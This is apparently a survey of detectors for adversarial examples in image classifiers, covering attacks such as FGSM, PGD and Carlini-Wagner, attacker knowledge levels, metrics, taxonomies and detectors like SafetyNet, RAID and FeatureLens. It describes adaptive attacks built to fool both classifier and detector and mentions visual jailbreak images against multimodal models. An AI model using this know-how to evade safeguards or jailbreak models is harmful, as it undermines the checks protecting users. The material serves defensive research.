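# Detectors of adversarial examples: how they are classified, how each family works and what the evidence shows

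## What a detector does and how detectors are classified

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A detector is a separate component that inspects the model's inputs and flags those that look adversarial, so that the system can refuse to act on them. The model that the detector protects is called the victim classifier.

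Early work on such attacks dealt with spam filters and support vector machines. Interest grew sharply after Szegedy and co-workers showed in 2013 that deep neural networks for image recognition are vulnerable too, and most research since then has concerned image classifiers. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, explain this focus by noting that people can easily see whether two images look alike and that image data have a simpler structure than graphs or audio. Similar attacks exist for other kinds of data (a few typos can mislead a text classifier), but most published results on detectors come from a few image datasets, usually MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many classes).

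### Adversarial examples and how attackers make them

Let f be the victim classifier, x a clean input and ε a limit on how far the attacker may move it. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, define an adversarial example as an input x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

*MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) instead requires that f(x′) differ from the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier classifies the clean input correctly. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

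The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network, GoogLeNet, then classified the picture as a gibbon, although a person sees no difference.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the model's score moves by ε·m·n. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by 5, although each pixel moves by only a hundredth of its range. With the same limit on each pixel, the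 combined effect grows with the number of pixels. They tested the idea on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on attacked ones, at ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

The double bars in the definition stand for a distance, and the choice of distance determines which changes count as small. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ (also called the max norm) is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker changes four pixels by 0.1 each, the L0 distance is 4, L1 is 0.4, L2 is 0.2 and L∞ is 0.1. An attack that completely changes three pixels is small under L0 but large under L∞, so a detector that does well under one norm may do badly under another.

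Nine attacks recur in the literature on detectors. Most use the gradient, which describes how the classifier's loss (its measure of error) changes as the input changes.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel once by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss).
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in many smaller steps and keeps the total change within ε.
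- PGD, projected gradient descent, works like BIM but begins at a random point within the allowed distance, often with several restarts.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that gives the wrong class a lead of at least k over every other class, where k sets how confident the mistake should be.
- DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the class changes.
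- JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map attack, uses gradients to rank the pixels by their influence and changes only a few of them.
- Square Attack needs no gradients: it tries random square patches of colour and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error.
- HopSkipJump also works through queries, which it uses to estimate the direction of the class boundary from the classifier's decisions.
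- AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks, among them Square Attack and a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and it succeeds on an image if any one of them does.

These attacks differ a good deal in strength. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Aldahdooh and colleagues classified 89.11% of clean images correctly. With an L∞ limit of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, its accuracy fell to 14.45% under FGSM, 1.9% under BIM and 0.78% under PGD. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the CW attack, notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, rather than to be the most damaging or least visible attack. An attack that fools the classifier more often is not necessarily harder to detect, because a larger perturbation may raise the success rate and also make the attack easier to spot, as Miller, Xiang and Kesidis note in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*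 (2019).

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the victim classifier and knowledge of the detector are separate matters, and published tests combine them in different ways.

The literature calls an attacker white-box, black-box or grey-box depending on how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights, and therefore the gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Aldahdooh and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the training data but does not know the architecture. Miller and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the type of model and how its owner trained it but does not have the training data, only other data from the same domain. Xu and colleagues use it for an attacker who has full access to the classifier while training a generator of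 adversarial examples but does not need that access afterwards.

The first two of these attackers train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim classifier, run a white-box attack on the surrogate, and submit the result to the victim. "Surrogate-based" is therefore the more exact name. The attack often works because adversarial examples are transferable, meaning an input that fools one model has a good chance of fooling another trained for the same task. Black-box access can be enough to build a surrogate. Miller and colleagues describe a procedure in which the attacker trains a first surrogate on a few labelled samples, creates new samples near its class boundaries, has the victim classifier label them, and retrains.

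The common scale for an attacker's knowledge of the detector has three levels and goes back to a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector prepares examples against the classifier alone. An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector is in place but not its parameters or training data, and so has to estimate how it will respond. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the detector itself and can search for inputs that fool both the detector and the classifier. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the detector as well as the classifier.

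In a paper on detectors, a "white-box" attacker may therefore know less than the term suggests. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors against white-, black- and grey-box attacks, but none of the attackers had any knowledge of the detector. Researchers disagree about how much an attacker should know in a fair test. Carlini and Wagner hold that a defence must withstand an attacker who is aware of it, whereas Miller and colleagues consider full knowledge of the detector less plausible than full knowledge of the classifier.

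### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nearly every detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score s(x) should be higher for attacked inputs than for clean ones, and the detector flags x when s(x) reaches the threshold. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a simple example. Its score is the gap between the probability that the victim classifier gives to its predicted class and the probability that a second, differently trained network gives to the same class. If the victim classifier is 99% sure of "gibbon" and the second network gives "gibbon" 10%, the score is 0.89. In other detectors the score is the output of a trained classifier, a distance from typical clean data, or how much a prediction changes when the image loses some detail.

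Three measures describe how well the score separates clean inputs from adversarial ones. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues and Granese and colleagues both leave out attacked inputs that failed to fool the victim classifier. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. Both rates depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector gives ten clean images the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70, and gives five adversarial examples the scores 0.25, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90.

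| Threshold | Adversarial examples flagged | Detection rate | Clean images flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, and Miller and colleagues fault Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study for not reporting false positive rates consistently. An operator usually chooses a tolerable false positive rate and sets the threshold to match. Attacks are rare in most real traffic, so the tolerable rate can be very low.

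The third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. The example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one attacked and one clean image, and the attacked image scores higher in 41 of them, so the AUROC is 0.82. A score no better than chance would give 0.5, and a perfect one would give 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. The example detector catches only two of the five attacked images if it may raise no false alarms.

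Granese and colleagues propose a stricter way of counting detections. They attack each clean image in several ways and credit the detector only if it flags every version that fooled the classifier, because a real attacker can choose the method and needs only one attack to go undetected. This lowers measured detection rates considerably. For example, a detector that catches each of five attacks 90% of the time, with independent misses, would catch all five on only 59% of images.

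Flagging an adversarial input is a more modest aim than classifying it correctly. A robust classifier, the main alternative defence, should still label an attacked image of a panda as "panda". A detector only has to flag the image so that the system can decline to answer. Refusal is a good outcome for a system that controls entry to a building, but a self-driving car that rejects its view of a stop sign still has to do something, and the detector doesn't help with that choice. Refusals also reduce accuracy on ordinary data, because the detector rejects some clean inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

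One argument for working on detection is that it should be easier than robust classification, since anyone with a good robust classifier can easily build a detector by flagging every input on which it disagrees with the ordinary classifier. Miller and colleagues accept that this works in principle but doubt that it is the best design. The two classifiers also disagree when one of them makes a mistake on a clean input, so if each errs on 5% of clean inputs, and on different ones, the detector has a false positive rate of 10%. The two defences can also work together. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation, which the detector can then find more easily.

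### How surveys classify detectors

Detectors are most often divided first by their training data. Supervised detectors are fitted on both clean and attacked inputs, and unsupervised detectors on clean inputs only. Aldahdooh and colleagues take this division from earlier reviews and add a second level, the mechanism by which the detector tells attacked inputs from clean ones. Their classification tree has nine branches.

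| Training | Mechanism | How the detector decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Auxiliary model | A classifier or threshold built on features of clean and attacked inputs | A separate network trained on clean and attacked images |
| Supervised | Statistical | Statistical properties that differ between clean and attacked inputs | Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), computed from distances to neighbouring data points |
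| Supervised | Network invariant | Differences in the activations, the values that the network's internal layers compute | SafetyNet, a classifier on coarsened late-layer activations |
| Unsupervised | Auxiliary model | Extra models that learn how clean inputs behave | Deep neural rejection (DNR), which rejects inputs when classifiers on the last layers are not confident enough |
| Unsupervised | Statistical | Distance from the distribution of clean data | I-defender, a probability model of hidden-layer values for each class |
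| Unsupervised | Denoiser | Comparison of the input with a cleaned version | MagNet, which measures the reconstruction error or the change in prediction |
| Unsupervised | Feature squeezing | Comparison of predictions before and after simplifying the input | Fewer colour levels and smoothing |
| Unsupervised | Network invariant | Departure from the activations usual for clean inputs | Neural-network invariant checking (NIC), with models for individual layers |
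| Unsupervised | Object-based | Match between visible parts and predicted class | UnMask, which checks whether a supposed bird has the features of a bird |

"Auxiliary model" is the loosest of these labels. Among supervised detectors, it covers those that use the logits (the classifier's raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) and those that use gradients, such as GraN, which measures the size of the gradient at each layer. It also includes supervised detectors that test how much predictions vary under random changes to the network.

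The division into supervised and unsupervised detectors is still in use. *NeuroTrace* (2026) classes LID as supervised and DNR and NIC as unsupervised. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) follows the same scheme and classes the detector by Lee and colleagues as supervised, even though it makes little use of attacks. That detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of each class and measures how far an input lies from it. It uses attacked inputs only in the last step, to fit a logistic regression that combines the distances from the different layers. Some detectors fit neither category neatly, such as those trained on clean data but tuned with known attacks.

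Another survey, by Miller and colleagues, also begins with supervised detectors, but it splits the unsupervised ones by whether they have an explicit null hypothesis, meaning a statistical model of inputs when there is no attack. A detector with such a model can estimate how improbable an input would be if nobody had tampered with it. Detectors without one, such as MagNet, rely on other signs of an attack. The simplest of these rejects any input for which the classifier's highest class probability is too low.

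Xu and colleagues' earlier scheme sorts detectors into three groups without regard to their training data. The first uses auxiliary models trained to recognise attacks, the second uses statistical comparisons, and the third checks prediction consistency by altering the input or the classifier and seeing whether the prediction holds. Other surveys sort by where in the system the defence sits. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), for example, lists under "Detector Sub-Network" an unsupervised detector that models hidden-layer outputs.

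The same mechanism can get different labels. The detector by Metzen and colleagues is a small network that reads the victim classifier's activations. Xu and colleagues call it an auxiliary model, while Aldahdooh and colleagues call it a network-invariant detector. Measuring how predictions vary when parts of the network randomly drop out is a consistency check in Xu's scheme and an auxiliary model in Aldahdooh's. Even within Aldahdooh's scheme, detectors that look at an input's nearest neighbours are "statistical" if they are supervised and "auxiliary" if they are not.

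It is easier to agree on what a detector measures, and supervised and unsupervised detectors often measure the same thing. Aldahdooh and colleagues list both kinds of detector for model uncertainty, nearest neighbours and principal component analysis, a method that re-expresses data along the directions in which they vary most. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) contains both versions of one detector, which edits inessential aspects of an image's style and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. One version is fitted on clean data alone, and the other also learns from adversarial examples. Classifying detectors by training data would separate these two, although their measurement is the same. The following sections therefore group detectors by the signal they use and treat training on adversarial examples as a further property of each detector.

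## Classifiers trained on attacked images and activations

Attack algorithms are public, so a defender who wants to train a detector can run FGSM, PGD or DeepFool against the victim classifier to generate as many adversarial examples as needed. If these examples share a consistent pattern, a second model can learn to recognise it, and detection becomes an ordinary classification problem with two classes, clean and attacked.

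*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) argues that attacks change images regularly enough for a detector to learn the pattern. This was still unclear in 2017, because an image usually has many perturbations that would fool the classifier, and a small model could hardly learn to spot the results if an attack chose among them irregularly. The paper draws on Tanay and Griffin's explanation that real images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that adversarial examples arise where a class boundary runs close to that region and nearly parallel to it. A small step off the region then crosses the boundary. On this view, an attack moves an image in a particular direction, towards a nearby class boundary, and a detector can learn such directions from examples.

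*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argues more generally that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This does not follow, since classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary test images. Even if the distributions differ, it may be impossible to tell which one a single image came from. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their statistical test usually needed a batch of about 50 attacked inputs, so they also trained a classifier to judge inputs one at a time.

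Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) argue in *RAID* that an attacked image must produce different activations from the original. The network assigns the two images different classes, so their output values must differ, which is possible only if values in earlier layers differ too. But the detector never sees the original, so this difference alone is not enough for detection. If an attack makes the network classify a panda as a gibbon, the detector has to distinguish the attacked panda's activations from those of real gibbons, which also differ from the clean panda's. Whether attacked pandas and real gibbons produce different activations has to be tested by experiment.

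### How a defender trains the detector

The experiments of Eniser and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10 follow the usual procedure closely.

1. They split the 10,000 test images of each dataset into two halves and removed every image that the victim classifier got wrong.
2. They ran an attack on the remaining images in both halves.
3. They discarded the attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly.
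4. They labelled the surviving attacked images "adversarial" and the unaltered ones "normal", and fitted the detector on one half.
5. They tested the detector on the other half.

Discarding failed attacks matters because a perturbation that doesn't fool the classifier is only a little noise, and a detector trained on such images learns to reject harmless inputs. Metzen and colleagues, however, made one attacked version of every training image, whether or not it fooled the classifier, and also counted every attacked image in their main tests.

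Before deployment, the defender also has to choose a threshold for the detector's score. Many classifiers use 0.5 by default, which can be a poor choice. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a detector that was trained on FGSM examples and then tested on a very weak PGD attack. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed many attacked images. But about 99% of the clean images it passed scored 0.001 or less, while over 99% of the attacked images it missed scored higher than that. A threshold of 0.001 would have given an accuracy above 99%. The detector had learned to rank the images correctly, and a defender who set the threshold to allow about 1% false alarms on clean images would have chosen a value near 0.001 without knowing anything about the new attack.

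### Classifiers that read the image

The simplest design gives the detector the same pixels as the victim classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes one such detector, which Gong and colleagues published in 2017. They attacked a trained classifier, added the adversarial images to the original training data, and trained a separate network to tell the two groups apart. Once trained, this network needs no access to the victim classifier's internal values. The original tests used FGSM and BIM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and Aldahdooh and colleagues put the detector's average detection rate at 90% or more on all three datasets.

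High figures like these depend on which attacks are tested. *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports on a small detector for handwritten digits, with two convolutional and two dense layers. The digit classifier reached 83% accuracy after the detector removed the images it flagged, but the detector flagged only half of the images when the attack was PGD.

Grosse and colleagues built the detector into the victim classifier. *GAT* (2019) summarises the idea as adding one class to a classifier's K ordinary classes and training the classifier to put every attacked input there. A digit classifier would have eleven outputs, ten for the digits and one for "adversarial". Grosse and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier and attacked it. They then trained a new classifier on clean and attacked inputs, with attacked inputs making up a third of each batch. For the main test,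 they attacked the new classifier directly rather than reusing examples made for the old one.

The classifier can then put an attacked input in the adversarial class, label it correctly despite the attack, or give it a wrong label. On MNIST it put 99.78% of FGSM examples in the adversarial class at ε = 0.2 and 99.93% at ε = 0.3. JSMA changes only some of the pixels and was harder to detect. The classifier put 83.76% of JSMA examples in the adversarial class and gave a wrong label to nearly all the others. It also put about 0.5% of clean digits in the adversarial class. Retraining lowered accuracy from 99.2% on clean digits to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

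Grosse and colleagues also tested two datasets that contain no images, with mixed results. DREBIN contains about 129,000 Android applications, including 5,560 malware samples. They described each application by 955 yes-or-no features. Before retraining, JSMA fooled the malware classifier almost every time by changing 2.3 features on average. After retraining, the attack still worked but had to change up to 5.8 features. The extra class did not help against FGSM. The other dataset, MicroRNA, has five measurements for each of 3,966 blood serum samples, some from people with breast cancer. At the strongest FGSM setting, a logistic regression with the extra class still made errors on 87.2% of attacked samples, while a neural network with a single hidden layer of four units made errors on 0.7%. Grosse and colleagues attribute the difference to logistic regression being too simple to learn where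 the attacked samples lie.

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) cautions that the good results on MNIST may not carry over to larger models and datasets, because all these models were small and had few classes. That caution seems justified, since Aldahdooh and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner later found the method did badly on CIFAR-10.

### Classifiers that read image statistics

Kherchouche and colleagues replaced the pixels with a short statistical description of the image. They took the method from research on image quality, which relies on the fact that natural photographs share certain statistical regularities and that manipulation disturbs them. The first step compares each pixel with its surroundings:

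normalised value = (pixel − local mean) / (local standard deviation + C),

where C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that C is 1 and that an attack raises a pixel by 4 levels on the scale of 0 to 255. In a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 1, the normalised value rises by about 2. In a patch of leaves with a standard deviation of 19, it rises by only 0.2. The normalisation therefore brings out noise in smooth areas, where a natural photograph should have little.

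Across a photograph, the normalised values form a regular, roughly bell-shaped histogram. The method fits a generalised Gaussian distribution to it, which is a bell curve with an extra parameter for how sharp the peak is and how heavy the tails are. This fit gives two numbers, one for shape and one for spread. The method then multiplies each pixel's normalised value by that of its neighbour, separately for the horizontal, vertical and two diagonal directions. It fits an asymmetric curve, whose left and right sides can differ in width, to each of the four sets of products. Each of these fits gives four numbers: the shape, mean, left spread and right spread. In the form common in image-quality research, the total is 2 + 4 × 4 = 18 features.

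A support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of points, can then separate clean from attacked images using these features. Kherchouche and colleagues trained theirs on clean images and PGD examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues summarize the original detection rates against FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool as at least 90% on MNIST and ImageNet and between 80% and 89% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result is a little surprising because handwritten digits are not natural scenes. On that dataset, the classifier may simply have learned how noise changes a plain background.

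### Classifiers that read activations

A detector can take the victim classifier's activations as input instead of the image's pixels. Metzen and colleagues attached a small convolutional network to one of the classifier's hidden layers. They trained the classifier on clean images, froze its weights, then trained the attached network to output the probability that an input was adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 32-layer residual network with 91.3% accuracy on clean images, and the detector was trained on 45,000 training images and an attacked version of each.

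The detector worked best when attached to a middle layer for FGSM and the iterative attacks, but a later layer was better for DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the middle layer already contains abstract features but still has the full spatial resolution.

They measured accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, the detector was over 80% accurate against every attack that brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% accurate against every attack that brought it below 10%. These figures count both missed attacks and false alarms as errors. If the two were equally common, 90% accuracy would mean a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate.

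Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with 10,000 training images and 500 test images. The detector's accuracy was at least 85% in every case except the weakest version of an iterative L2 attack, where it did no better than chance. But a detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack reached 78% on the weak version, which shows that the weak perturbations were detectable even though training on them directly had failed.

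They also proposed to generate the attacks afresh during training. In the ordinary procedure the adversarial examples are a fixed set, which the attacker made without regard to the detector. In the new one, each image in a training batch has an even chance of being attacked, and the attack uses the gradients of both networks. At every step it moves the pixels by

(1 − σ) · sign(gradient of the classifier's loss) + σ · sign(gradient of the detector's loss),

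multiplied by a small step size. With σ = 0 the attack tries only to fool the classifier, and with σ = 1 only the detector. Training draws σ at random between 0 and 1, so the detector meets many compromises between the two aims. The detector's weights keep changing, so the same image gets a different perturbation each time it comes up. There was a risk that the detector and the attack would chase each other in circles, but Metzen and colleagues found that training converged without careful tuning. In their own test the resulting detector kept an accuracy above 70% against this kind of attack, which could bring the ordinary detector close to chance.

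Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) thought a detector like Metzen's was too easy to attack because its output changes smoothly with its input, which gives an attacker useful gradients. They also hypothesized that attacks produce patterns of activation in the late layers that natural images do not. In *SafetyNet*, they proposed a detector that makes these activations coarser by recording only whether each one is above or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the activations 0.0, 0.3, 2.1 and 0.9 become the code 0011. A variant uses four levels.

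A support vector machine then compares the code of a new input with codes from the training set. Each stored code c′ contributes to the score in proportion to

exp(−‖c − c′‖² / 2σ²),

where c is the new code and σ, which has nothing to do with the σ in Metzen's method, sets how quickly the influence of a stored code fades with distance. For codes of zeros and ones, the squared distance is just the number of positions in which they differ. If σ is 0.5, a stored code that differs in one position has a weight of about 0.14, and one that differs in five positions has a weight of about 0.00005. Small changes to an image therefore have almost no effect on the score unless its code is already close to a stored one, and an attacker who follows gradients gets little guidance.

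Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on a 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and on VGG19, a 19-layer network, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attacks were FGSM, two iterative attacks and DeepFool. When training and test used the same attack, SafetyNet did about as well as Metzen's detector. SafetyNet discards nearly all the detail in the activations, so that detail evidently contributed little to detection. Aldahdooh and colleagues put SafetyNet's original detection rates at 80–89% on CIFAR-10 and 70–79% on ImageNet.

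The lower figure for ImageNet fits an observation by Lu and colleagues about DeepFool. With a thousand classes, an image's class often has a very similar neighbor, such as another breed of dog, and the attack can reach it without producing strange activations. When they required DeepFool to move the image to a class outside the original five most likely, detection became much easier.

They also found that adversarial examples with a confident wrong label had more abnormal activations than those that only just crossed the boundary, so on CIFAR-10 the system also rejects an image if its second-highest class probability is more than a quarter of the highest. An image with 70% for "dog" and 28% for "cat" has a ratio of 0.4 and would be rejected. To pass this check, an attacker needs a more confident mistake, which makes the activations more unusual. However, the check also rejected 7.22% of clean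 CIFAR-10 images.

Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a detector by Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues that uses a histogram of the first convolutional layer's output. Attacks raise some of the histogram's peaks and lower its remaining values. Another detector, by Carrara and colleagues, records at several layers where an input's activations lie relative to dense groups of other inputs. An attacked image of a panda might have activations near those of pandas in early layers and near those of gibbons in later ones, and a detector that uses only one layer would miss this change.

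RAID, the detector by Eniser and colleagues, trains a simple classifier on the activations of a partly random selection of neurons. To select them, it records the activation of every neuron outside the input and output layers for clean images and for their attacked versions, and calculates the difference between each neuron's two averages. It then drops the neurons with the smallest differences and picks a certain number of the rest at random. In the main experiments, the simple classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The victim classifiers were modest in size. The one for MNIST had 320 neurons and an accuracy of 99.31% on clean images, and the one for CIFAR-10 had 2,208 neurons and an accuracy of 82.27%.

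Choosing neurons at random also lets a defender train a pool of detectors, each on different neurons, and pick one at random for each input. Eniser and colleagues argue that an attacker would then have to fool all of them.

Eniser and colleagues tested RAID on six attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, CW and JSMA. They state that it outperformed two earlier detectors by up to 88%. Aldahdooh and colleagues put its average detection rate at 80–89% on MNIST and at 90% or more on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 rate needs some caution because Eniser and colleagues set the L∞ limit for FGSM, BIM and PGD to 0.3 on both datasets. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is nearly ten times the limit at which PGD already fools the CIFAR-10 classifier of Aldahdooh and colleagues almost every time. Perturbations that large are easier to detect than the ones an attacker would need.

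### FeatureLens and other recent work

Recent detectors have not all moved deeper into the network. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, went back to image statistics and small classifiers. Their detector describes each image by 51 numbers and needs no access to the victim classifier:

- Nine features describe how the image's energy is distributed between coarse and fine detail, which the detector calculates with a Fourier transform.
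- Thirty-nine features describe brightness gradients, meaning how sharply and in which direction brightness changes from pixel to pixel. Thirty-six of them form a histogram of directions.
- Two features measure the density of edges and the strength of texture.
- One feature measures how far the image lies from a reference set of clean images.

Yang and colleagues tried three classifiers on these features: a support vector machine, a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and XGBoost, which builds 100 small decision trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The classifiers have 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, compared with roughly a million for a typical deep detector. XGBoost relied most on the share of energy at middle frequencies, the entropy of the frequency spectrum and one of the gradient directions.

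The paper supports its choice of features with two theorems, which prove less than their presentation suggests. The first shows that an attack moves an image in the feature space by at least as much as it changes two of the features, which is true of any distance that includes those features. The second shows that a straight boundary can separate an attacked image from its clean original, but this is true of any two distinct points. A useful detector needs one boundary that separates thousands of clean images from thousands of attacked ones, and the evidence that such a boundary exists comes from the experiments.

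Yang and colleagues used 3,000 clean and 3,000 attacked images for each of FGSM, PGD and CW, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They also used DAmageNet, an existing dataset of adversarial ImageNet images. When the training and test images came from the same attack, FeatureLens's accuracy ranged from 97.80% to 99.85%. A competing detector based on which units in the victim classifier are active, much like SafetyNet, reached 98.12% to 98.92% in the same tests. FeatureLens with XGBoost was therefore only about one percentage point more accurate on known attacks, although it doesn't use the victim classifier's activations.

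Yang and colleagues' main claim is that the detector generalises, which they tested by training it on one attack at a time and testing it on the other three. With the support vector machine, a detector trained on PGD examples scored 97.85% on FGSM, 98.00% on CW and 97.00% on DAmageNet. One trained on CW scored 98.25% on FGSM and 98.35% on PGD, but 88.79% on DAmageNet. The lowest score for any of the three classifiers was 86.17%, for the neural network trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet.

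The averages that Yang and colleagues report are less clean than these individual figures because they include a mixed test set that contains the training attack. For the two detectors just described, leaving out the mixed set changes the average by less than half a point, so the claim doesn't depend on it. Yang and colleagues also describe DAmageNet as reserved for testing, although they report results for detectors trained on it. The narrow choice of attacks is a more serious limit. FGSM and PGD follow the same gradient and differ mainly in the number of steps, so detecting one after training on the other is weak evidence that a detector would catch a new kind of attack.

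On DAmageNet, XGBoost trained on CW had an accuracy of 89.84% but an AUROC of 0.9925, so most of its errors came from a badly placed threshold.

In their last experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the detector on visual jailbreaks, which are images altered so that a model that handles both pictures and text will answer requests it should refuse. Accuracy was 86.82% when each pixel could change by up to 16 levels out of 255, and 98.20% when there was no limit on the change. They present this as adaptation to a new threat. However, they split the jailbreak images into training and test sets, and they do not make clear whether the detector, which they call "pre-trained", learned from the training set. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the claim about unseen attacks than the tests across FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet.

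The clean half of the training data can also be unrepresentative. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) tested a supervised detector on data from particle physics, where researchers train classifiers on simulated collisions and apply them to real ones. The detector was trained only on simulated events, both clean and attacked. On real collisions recorded in 2012 by CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, it recognised about 80% of events as clean at demanding thresholds and wrongly flagged the rest as adversarial. It also flagged certain clean simulated events every time the researchers retrained it, so chance variation in training does not explain those errors.

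## Density, distance and uncertainty scores trained on attacks

Other detectors start from a description of clean images and use attacked ones only to adjust it. They calculate one or more scores for how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of clean training images. They are based on the hypothesis that an adversarial example lies away from the region that clean images of its predicted class occupy inside the network. If an attack causes an image of a panda to be labelled "gibbon", for example, the image's activations should be unusual for a gibbon.

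Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, take up Tanay and Griffin's idea of a thin region of natural images and assume that attacks push images off it. They reason that a move within the region would change what the picture shows, while an attack changes only the label. They distinguish three places where the attacked image could end up:

- It may lie far from the region of the predicted class, where a measure of distance or density finds it easily.
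- It may lie close to that region and also close to the boundary between the two classes. Distance helps less here, but the network's prediction should be unstable.
- It may lie close to the region but far from the boundary, in a pocket that the classifier wrongly assigns to the class. Such an image is hard to detect by either method.

These detectors compare activations because pixel distances would be of little use, since an attacked image of a panda is by construction very close to the original. Feinman and colleagues also expect the classes to have a simpler arrangement in later layers than in pixel space.

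A defender could set a threshold on a single score of this kind without running any attack. Most published detectors calculate several scores, however, and have to decide how much each should count. They usually do so with logistic regression, which turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into a probability that the input is adversarial:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …))).

The defender fits the weights w and the constant b on clean and attacked images, which makes the detector supervised. It still learns far less from the attacks than the detectors in the previous section do. With two scores, for example, the regression fits only three numbers.

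### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues combine two scores. One is a kernel density estimate, which measures how many training images of the predicted class lie near the input:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

φ(x) stands for the activations of the last hidden layer, and the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of the class that the network predicts for x. As in SafetyNet, the nearest training images count most, and σ, here called the bandwidth, sets how quickly an image's weight falls with distance. K is therefore high for an input in the middle of a dense group and near zero for an isolated one.

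As a check, they ran BIM on a few handwritten digits and calculated the density after every step. The density under the original class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the label changed.

The other score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. Networks normally use all their units once training is over. Feinman and colleagues leave dropout on, run the same image through the network 50 times, and measure how much the outputs vary. For a single output y, the score is the variance over the passes:

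U = (mean of y²) − (mean of y)².

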